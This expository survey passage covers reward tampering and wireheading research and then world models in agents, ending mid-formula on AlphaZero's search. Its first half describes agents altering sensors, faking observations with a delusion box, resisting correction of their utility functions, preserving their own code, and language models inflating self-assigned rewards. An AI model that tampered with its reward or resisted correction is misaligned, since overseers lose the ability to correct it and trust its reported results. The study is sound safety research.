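Hibbard's 2001 proposal would have made human happiness the signal that reinforces a machine's behaviour. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he accepts that this had a serious flaw, because an AI could get more reward by altering people so that they look happier. Getting reward by manipulating whatever measures or delivers it is often called *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. Their rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains.

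### Choosing by outcome or by reading

Suppose the courier robot's reward signal comes from a sensor that it can reach. It can do honest work or alter the sensor.

| | Utility of the outcome | Reward reading |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Alter the sensor | 0 | 10 |

Two robots with the same world model would both predict all four numbers correctly. If one of them maximises the predicted reading, it alters the sensor, because 10 is more than 6. If the other scores predicted outcomes with its present utility function, which doesn't count readings, it chooses to work, because 6 is more than 0.

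Both robots choose actions by predicting their consequences, and both keep their beliefs separate from their preferences, so separation alone doesn't prevent tampering. The utility function also has to depend on the state of the world rather than on a measurement of it. A better world model would only help the first robot find more ways to tamper.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the gap between the two columns as

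observed reward = dₛ(inner reward),

where the inner reward is what a judge who sees the true state s would give, and dₛ is any distortion present in that state. Honest work leaves the inner reward unchanged. Altering the sensor makes dₛ return 10 whatever the judge gives.

### Four agents with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) described a general form of this kind of tampering. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box uses to convert what the world sends into what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau considered what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box.

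A reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step if a delusion box exists but goes unused. If P is its probability that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. If the box exists, exploration can raise P above that threshold.

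A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. If the real work takes five steps and faking the observations takes two, the agent uses the delusion box once P exceeds 1/8. This agent has no reward signal to corrupt, but it can still fake success because its designers defined its goal in terms of observations. A courier whose goal is "the camera shows a parcel on the right doorstep" could likewise achieve it with a photograph.

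A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it programs the delusion box to output something predictable. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it has programmed itself, so it has good reason not to keep using the box.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the reward-seeking agent into a program that sets the box to output zero. They argue that the agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because it already gets full reward from the box and only needs to keep that arrangement going.

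"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would observe the world accurately, but it would have no reason to do useful tasks such as delivering parcels, or to avoid informative experiments that hurt people.

### Utility functions defined on a world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a solution that also works for agents with more ordinary goals. In his design, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. Hibbard's example is his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief.

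If h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model it has learned and z is one way the hidden states of that model might have unfolded, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over every possible z.

Observations affect this total by changing the probabilities of the hidden states. An observation that the agent knows to be fake doesn't make a good state more probable.

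In one of Hibbard's worked examples, the agent observes a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 for each correct guess about the next value. If it keeps observing the variable, it is certain of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, it can no longer follow the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

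Hibbard supports the design with examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The examples also depend on the world being partly random. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe its environment, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by deceiving itself.

A more practical difficulty is that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. Hibbard suggests including specifications for the agent to match against its model later. If the utility is 1 "when John Smith is healthy", the specifications might include Smith's name, address and photographs. A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things. If the closest match to "a parcel on the doorstep" is the model's concept of a picture of a parcel on a doorstep, the courier can again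 get its utility from photographs instead of delivering parcels.

### Learning the model with an agent that doesn't act

A utility function based on a learned model is only as accurate as the model, so it should improve as the agent learns more. But an agent that maximises its current, approximate utility function may try to prevent those improvements, because they would change what it pursues. Hibbard's 2015 book (first released in 2014) addresses this problem with a two-stage design in which most of the learning happens before the agent can act.

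The first-stage agent only looks for the most probable model of the history it has observed. To learn about people, it needs to see how they respond to actions, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks with one person and never with other surrogates, which is meant to stop any of them from building a model of society. The first-stage agent watches these conversations and eventually reports its model.

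Hibbard argues that this agent has no motive to report a false model. Its score depends on how well the model fits a history that is already complete, so nothing it reports can raise the score. The agent also does not predict what people will do with the report. Later proposals for predictors with no stake in outcomes have a similar aim. However, the argument covers only the agent that learns. The surrogates' safety depends on the separate assumption that one person's conversation is too little to make them dangerous.

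The second-stage agent acts, using the model to work out what people value. It shows possible futures to simulated versions of real people, asks each person to rate every future from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings. It consults people as they were at the end of the learning stage, because if it consulted them as they would be in each future, it could raise the average by changing them. This removes the flaw in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, but the ratings don't reflect what people come to value later. The book also discusses how an AI's values might change along with humanity's.

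### Present and future utility functions

In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard explains why he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine. His world model predicts that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He judges that future by what he values now, so it looks bad to him, even if his future self would be content with it.

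Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove results about when an agent will reason this way. They imagine a chess program that plays through a text interface and discovers a bug. A certain command will change the program's utility function to one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether the program submits the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge future events, and on whether it expects the change to affect its future choices.

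Suppose the program earns 0.6 per step by playing chess and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9. Continuing to play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose also that it can rewrite its utility function while making an ordinary move, and that it wins nothing afterwards because the new function places no value on chess.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future choices to follow | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
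|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future utility function | either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | present utility function | present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present utility function | future policy | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function because its future self would then assign a utility of 1 to every step, and it counts that utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change because it assumes that it will go on playing chess as before, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its future self would play badly after the change, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function.

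The theorem doesn't cover tampering with observations. If the chess program's utility function counts reported wins, a realistic agent could still hack the chessboard program to report wins it hasn't earned. To be protected from both kinds of tampering, an agent therefore needs a utility function that refers to outcomes, as Hibbard proposed, and must judge the future by its current version of that function.

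A realistic agent also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one, so it resists designers who try to correct a mistake in it. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about their values, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both kinds of tampering with *causal influence diagrams*. These use squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows for causal influence. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path

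action → state of the world → reward,

but there may also be a path

action → reward function → reward.

In a causal diagram, an agent can gain by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. If no such path passes through the reward function, the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. A path through the reward function makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one.

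Their running example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. Different designs lead to different behaviour:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, then collects both |
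| Uses its present reward function and foresees that a change would alter its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and plans as if it will never change | Passes the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about a fixed but unknown goal | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

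The agent that plans as if its reward function will never change resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. Ignoring the effects of self-modification looked like a defect in the earlier agent, which could damage itself by accident, but it leaves this one open to correction. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) achieves something similar by applying Armstrong's utility indifference to a fixed outer reward function that refers to a replaceable inner one. In simulations of the car factory, this agent did not lobby against replacing the inner function at any of eight levels of lobbying power, while an agent without utility indifference lobbied at seven of them.

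The agent that treats corrections as evidence is closer to Yudkowsky's AI, which regards its supergoal as a fallible hypothesis. It has a reason to seek out corrections, not just tolerate them. But it never observes the intended goal directly, so its designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to that goal. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

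In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to its camera lens. Their solutions include Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. This works only if the agent's beliefs contain the relevant information and the reward function interprets them correctly.

The second condition is hard to maintain while the agent is still learning. Suppose the courier's model represents 90% confidence that the parcel has arrived as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still treats the first number as the chance of arrival would favour leaving parcels undelivered, even though neither the utility function nor the robot's belief about the parcel has changed. A courier that foresaw this might resist improvements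 to its world model to protect its preferences.

### Desires that reward keeps rewriting

In the designs discussed so far, programmers write the utility or reward function, or at least specify how to learn it. In brain-like learners, reward continually trains the part that evaluates plans. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes pictures such a learner as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The demon stands for a simple learning rule. When an event brings more or less reward than the agent's desires predicted, the rule adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

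The agent makes plans using its current desires and can't look up the reward for an imagined event. It therefore pursues whatever past rewards have made desirable, which may include reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward and nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak kind.

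A wireheading drive may not form, partly because the learning rule changes desires only when the reward differs from what was predicted. Suppose a child has learned to expect 5 units of reward from candy. When candy brings 5 units, the prediction error is zero and no desires change. If the child later learns that candy works by producing certain signals in the brain, that knowledge alone doesn't make the signals desirable, because the desire for candy already predicts the reward. Timing may also matter, because if the rule mainly credits thoughts that come slightly before the reward, it will tend to favour the candy over the reward signal.

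A robot that had only earned reward by making deliveries might therefore value deliveries and have no interest in altering its sensor. But if it altered the sensor by accident and received a reward of 10 when it expected 6, the surprise could make it want to alter the sensor again. Byrnes concludes that a robot controlled by a remote reward button won't necessarily want to grab the remote, though he still considers the button a bad way to control a robot.

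He is more worried that the agent will interfere with the learning rule. People may not mind if their taste in ice cream changes, but they would mind if something in their brain gradually made them stop loving their children. An agent that understood how its desires were being edited would by default try to stop the edits, unless it had come to want them to continue.

Byrnes also describes a variant that separates beliefs from preferences more clearly. Learned *assessments* predict particular results of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating a lot. A simpler function uses these predictions to score the plan, adding points for food when the animal is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. The animal's preference can therefore change as soon as its hunger does, without trial and error. Byrnes thinks human and animal brains work this way, and that a similar design could let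 people change an AI's goals immediately.

### Tampering in trained models

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives a learning agent a way to refuse edits to its values. Before it learns from a new experience, the agent forecasts the results of two updates, one that includes the experience and one that leaves it out. It scores both with a frozen estimate based on its current values, and accepts the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. In the courier's case, a reading of 10 from an altered sensor would teach the robot to tamper again, and the robot would score that future poorly under its current values.

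The researchers added this check to two standard learning algorithms and tested them in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The check reduced reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designers intended. The agents earned nearly as much true reward as an ideal comparison agent. But because the check relies on the agent's current values, it could reject experience that would correct a mistake in them.

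Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when a model controls its own reward without such a check. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles, with 500 rounds in each training run. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself but received an external score as its reward. In the control condition, it received the external score and didn't grade itself.

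The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. The control model scored about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Tampering didn't always replace doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

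The external score for summaries measured their overlap with a reference text, so a reasonable summary could score low. Some of the 0.55 gap may come from this scoring method rather than from overconfidence. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence of tampering, because the two conditions used the same self-grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect reward, for example to influence whether people deploy them.

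The experiment doesn't show that the models planned to tamper. Training made outputs more likely when they earned more reward than usual, so a model could have learned to write high grades without predicting what a grade would do. Researchers could investigate this by telling a trained model that its grade no longer affects anything and checking, without further training, whether the inflation falls. If it fell, that would suggest the model was using a belief about what its grades do. If it continued, the model might be acting out of habit, or it might not have believed what it was told.

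## Agents built without a world model

Most fixes for reward tampering rely on a world model, because a utility function can refer to a parcel only if something in the agent represents the parcel. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to show that robots could do without one. Robots at the time usually turned their sensor readings into a model of the room, used it to plan a route and then followed the route. The model could be out of date by then if, for example, somebody had moved a chair. Brooks, whose slogan was that the world is its own best model, thought a robot should keep looking at the room instead.

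### Brooks's layered robots

Brooks built his robots in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors through a few simple machines and can run without the layers above it. His first such robot, Allen, had three layers.

The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. Sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby surfaces, and each reading acted as a push away from that surface, four times as strong at half the distance. With a person half a metre to its left and a wall one metre to its right, Allen would get a push of 4 to the right and 1 to the left, so it would move right. A separate machine stopped the wheels if anything was straight ahead. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move away.

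The second layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds and added a pull in that direction to the bottom layer's pushes, so Allen wandered without bumping into things. The third looked for distant open space and steered towards it, correcting for any detours the bottom layer caused.

All of these are direct links. Allen never predicts a collision and has no number for how bad one would be. If someone padded all the furniture so that collisions did no harm, Allen would avoid it as carefully as before.

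A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. One behaviour drove it towards things shaped like tables, and another turned it to face things shaped like cans. When the wheels stopped, the arm reached out, and when something broke a light beam between the fingers, the hand closed. These parts sent each other almost no messages, because each reacted to the situation the others had produced. If a person put a can between Herbert's fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back just as if Herbert had found the can. Herbert could therefore cope with cans that appeared or vanished unexpectedly, but it could not assess whether a can was worth fetching.

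Brooks rejected traditional representation schemes, in which a robot keeps an objective model of individual things and tracks them over time. He also rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models of the world. Critics took him to be against all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study named after his best-known paper, quotes his reply that this criticism was invalid.

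Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's laboratory, had a partial world model. As Toto followed the walls, it set up a new behaviour for each landmark it found and linked it to the neighbouring ones. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through its neighbours until it reached Toto's current position, and Toto used the direction it came from to decide which way to go. The linked behaviours served as a map, but each one was also part of the controller. Unlike Allen, Toto could use what it had learned to reach many different destinations.

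### A stored response for every situation

Brooks and his students designed their robots' reactions by hand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed having a planner generate them. The planner receives a goal and a description of what each action does, and works out in advance how to react in every situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a *universal plan*. The robot then checks which situation it is in and carries out the stored reaction. All reasoning about consequences happens while the planner is making the plan, before the robot acts.

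Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such plans would be far too large. A robot with n on–off sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, so even if it only decides whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits with g simple logic gates, which is at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹. For there to be as many circuits as plans, a robot needs about 63 gates with 10 sensors, 31,000 with 20, and 20 million with 30. Settling for roughly the right action doesn't help much, since even deciding whether to act requires this many gates.

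Ginsberg's test case was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs a response to each. He also discussed Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps knocking the blocks about. Once the baby has moved the first block twice, a person might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The choice depends on many details, such as whose baby it is, and Ginsberg saw no reason to expect a compact table to cover them all. He accepted stored responses for tasks like walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than thought.

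*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) replies that storing reactions uses more space to save time, and that some increase in space is worth it. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) attacks the counting argument itself, which shows that an *arbitrary* mapping from sensor readings to actions needs an enormous circuit. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an even larger circuit. But real tasks have regularities that a small circuit can exploit.

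To prove the point, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Its decision-making part has only 152 gates. Its visual part can place a handful of markers on the scene, move them, and report what lies under each. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack to be copied, finds another block with the same letter, and moves a marker up from that block to check whether anything is on top. If so, it puts the top block on the table and repeats the check. Once the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves its first marker up one place. It handled a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and it would have acted correctly in every one.

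Chapman says that Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because almost everything in such a model would be irrelevant. To dig out a block, a robot doesn't need to identify the blocks on top. But Chapman knew that moving the top block exposes the one beneath, and he built the digging routine around that fact. If blocks began to stick together, he would have to redesign the routine, whereas a planner might only need a new description of what lifting a block does. He concedes that Pengi, an earlier program that plays a video game and has the same architecture, works only in its own domain, doesn't improve with practice and can't handle some new situations.

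Later results partly supported each side. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers showed that universal plans for stacking N blocks grow only as N³, while the number of arrangements grows roughly as Nᴺ. For nine blocks those figures are 729 and about 387 million. The plans stay small because they use rules with variables, such as "if something is on the block you need, move it", which cover many arrangements at once. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no method can always produce universal plans that are small, quick to use and reliable at finding a solution when there is one. Without the speed requirement this is easy, because the "plan" can be a small program that runs a planner.

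### Recovering a world model from a policy

The planning dispute was about how much an agent must store to pursue one goal, or one kind of goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the policy of any agent that can pursue many different goals contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, even if nobody gave the agent a world model.

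The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. A *goal-conditioned* agent is a policy that takes a goal and what has happened so far, and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem holds however the agent chooses its actions.

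The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the courier arrives on time with probability 0.8 whenever it takes the bridge. We ask it to do one of two things:

- press the left button, then cross ten times and be on time at most r times
- press the right button, then cross ten times and be on time more than r times.

The courier does the same thing after pressing either button, so its choice of button is a bet on how many crossings will be on time. When r is 7, the left option succeeds with probability 0.32 and the right with 0.68, so an ideal courier presses right. When r is 8, the left option succeeds with probability 0.62, so it presses left. Only a courier that acts as if the chance of being on time is between about 0.74 and 0.84 would switch at r = 8. With 100 crossings, an ideal courier would switch at r = 80, which narrows the range to 0.794 to 0.804. Nothing else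 about the world affects the bet, because the courier can always return to the start for another crossing.

A less competent courier may switch at slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. In the ten-crossing test, it can therefore press either button when r is 8, but it must choose correctly at every other value.

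Repeating this for every transition gives an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent never falls short of the best possible agent, and at most 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is 0.32 at depth 51 but falls to 0.10 at depth 501. So even an agent that does much worse than the best possible one must have learned a lot about its world if it can handle long enough goals.

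Rare events are an exception. If the bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.006 even for a perfect agent. That is six times the probability of a collapse, so the courier may have learned nothing about collapses.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not reveal any model. If the courier only ever has to maximise its chance of being on time after its next action, it needs to know that the bridge is better than the ford, but not by how much. Its policy would be the same whether the bridge gave it an 80% or a 95% chance of being on time. No procedure can use such an agent's policy to put a useful limit on a transition probability.

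The theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots. Allen mostly reacted to what was in front of it. Herbert always carried out the same long sequence of steps, and nobody could give it an either-or goal about how ten attempts would turn out. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents cannot handle a wide range of long goals without a world model, which is a claim about much more flexible agents than Brooks had built.

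The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method's average error was still low, and it fell at about the theorem's worst-case rate as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the theorem's assumptions are stricter than the method needs, at least in small worlds.

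Savage's theorem assigns beliefs that may be false, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the actual probabilities, because they start from an agent that succeeds. They also describe a version closer to Savage's, in which the agent only has to act competently according to its own model. Asking the same questions then recovers that model, including its mistakes.

### Randomising, hidden states and uneven competence

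Richens and colleagues assumed an agent that never randomises and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that chooses between two options by coin toss has a failure rate of 0.5, and its choices reveal nothing. Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the better option whenever one option is much better, so the point where its preference switches still carries information. With 50 trials and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11 for a failure rate of 0 and about 0.18 for a failure rate of 0.4.

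The result also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. The courier could wander at random until it had happened to cross the bridge ten times, without ever knowing that it had. Only its first choice, between the two buttons, would require any knowledge. This extension works because the goals refer to the true states of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be perfect without knowing anything about how that world works. Someone else must therefore be able to check whether the agent has succeeded. The agent must also have unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

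Cifuentes also found simpler questions that serve the same purpose. One can ask the courier to choose between being late on its next crossing and being on time for r crossings in a row. If the true chance of being on time is 0.8, the probability of being late once is 0.2, compared with 0.21 for seven on-time crossings in a row and 0.17 for eight. An ideal courier therefore prefers the on-time run when r is seven but the late crossing when r is eight, which places the chance of being on time between about 0.797 and 0.812.

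A more serious problem is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent never randomises and chooses actions using only its current state and goal, no upper bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for all goals at every depth. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that completes some step 95% as often as the best agent would complete 14 such steps in a row less than half as often as the best agent.

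Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent's answers fit a chosen failure rate. If they do, the probability implied by those answers is close to the true one. In their experiments, the guaranteed error at depth 100 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier bound. But the check requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so an auditor can use it only on parts of the world the auditor already understands.

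In one test, agents had to navigate a maze with 625 positions. When the experimenters placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agents reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agents often got stuck going in circles. These agents did have a world model, which the experimenters had built from limited experience and used to plan the routes. The result therefore supports the method as a way of finding gaps in a known model, but is weaker evidence about an agent whose workings nobody understands. Lu and colleagues show that, outside the certified transitions, one can construct a false model of the world in which an incompetent agent's behaviour looks competent. An auditor can't tell from such behaviour whether the agent has false beliefs or plans badly.

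All these results concern new goals in a fixed world. Coping with changes in the world itself is a different kind of flexibility. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a thermostat that has been connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat increases its output, which makes the room colder still. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that still does well after a wide enough range of such changes must have learned which things cause which. This takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because an agent could plan perfectly in an unchanged world without knowing which of two linked quantities causes the other to change.

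### Recovering a model is not the same as being able to edit it

A universal plan that covered every goal as well as every situation would be a goal-conditioned agent, so the theorem would apply to it. By testing such a table with enough either-or questions, an engineer could work out that the bridge route is on time 80% of the time. But if roadworks then reduced the chance to 30%, the engineer would have to rewrite every response that depended on the old figure, because no single entry would contain it. The engineer could also correct the recovered model and build a planner around it, but that would be a second agent, and the original table would still send couriers over the bridge.

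Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that beliefs are separate from preferences, which would require a model that an engineer can correct separately from the preferences.

The theorem also assumes part of that separation, because the agent receives its goal from outside as an input and pursues whichever goal it is given. Toto had a simple input of this kind, since a person could choose its destination. A rat has none, so experimenters can only guess what it wants from its behavior. The theorem's method of inferring beliefs works only if the investigator knows what the agent is trying to do.

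### Planning inside trained networks

Some researchers have looked for forecasts directly inside trained networks. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can leave a box stuck for good. In 2019 Arthur Guez and others at DeepMind trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, with no planner or world model. The network goes through several rounds of internal computation before each move. It solved more levels when given extra rounds before its first move, whereas an agent that merely reacted to the board would not have benefited from them.

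Thomas Bush and others studied a network of this type in 2025 using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network's activity contained information about its future moves that was not easy to read from the board. Together, the predictions showed whole routes, which grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and changed when they ran into an obstacle.

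A probe can find information that the network never uses. Richens and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether a model is in the network or in the probe. Bush and his co-authors therefore altered the network's activity along the directions the probes had found. In levels with a short route and a long one, they could often make the player take the long route, or push a box along it. This is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes detect.

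In a further study from 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and others examined how such a network plans and found that particular parts of its memory store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The connections between these parts encode how each move changes a box's position, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which makes room for an alternative. The researchers describe the connections as part of a learned transition model. The network thus seems to have learned a partial world model that nobody designed, and to use it for planning.

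The network's planning doesn't show that its beliefs and preferences are separate. Bush's interventions changed the plan, which is neither a belief about what pushing does nor a preference over where the boxes end up. Training gave the network one aim, which is built into the mechanism that extends routes backwards from the targets. If the player now had to keep boxes off the targets, an engineer would know of no single number to change. The network works out a new route in each new level, but an outcome devaluation test would probably make it look habitual, because there would be no way to inform it that boxes on targets had lost their value.

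The evidence from chess is similar but less complete. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They had the network choose moves in a single pass, without the program's usual search. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, they replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly different position and measured how much this disturbed its choice. The effect was unusually large at the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply. A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

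A strong player might know the second move of a familiar combination by heart, so predicting that move doesn't always require looking ahead. But Jenner and his co-authors also found parts of the network that carried information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square, as one would expect if the later move helped to determine the immediate one. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found signs that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though the extent varies greatly between positions.

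Leela's developers trained the chess network to match the moves preferred by a search that examined many continuations, so its look-ahead may be a compressed form of that search. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, so it is better evidence that planning can arise without a planner to copy.

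## AlphaZero, MuZero and plans turned into fast responses

Leela's developers took their training method from AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind announced in 2017. AlphaZero plans by searching through possible continuations, and DeepMind trained the program's neural network to reproduce the results of those searches. The program therefore contains both consequence reasoning, in the search, and a faster approximation of it, in the network.

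### The parts of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's world model is the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, perfect knowledge of the rules of Go (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The program uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. It still has to predict the opponent's replies, which it does by choosing moves for both sides.

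AlphaZero's utility function scores each finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). If AlphaZero could follow every continuation to the end of the game, it would need only the rules and these three numbers to choose its moves.

Chess has far too many continuations to search exhaustively, so AlphaZero relies on a neural network that evaluates a position in a single pass. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the average final score. The move probabilities form a policy that can be used without search. The estimate v is like a cached value, and it mixes beliefs about consequences with preferences over outcomes.

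Suppose v is 0.1 in two positions. In a quiet position, AlphaZero would win 10% of the time and draw the rest. In a sharp position, it would win 55% of the time and lose 45%. If a tournament then made a draw as bad as a loss, the quiet position would be worth −0.8 and the sharp one would still be worth 0.1. The network would keep outputting 0.1 for both. An engineer could avoid the problem by training the network to predict wins, draws and losses separately.

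### A small search

The search consists of many *simulations*. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet, which the network then evaluates. At every step along the way, the simulation takes the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

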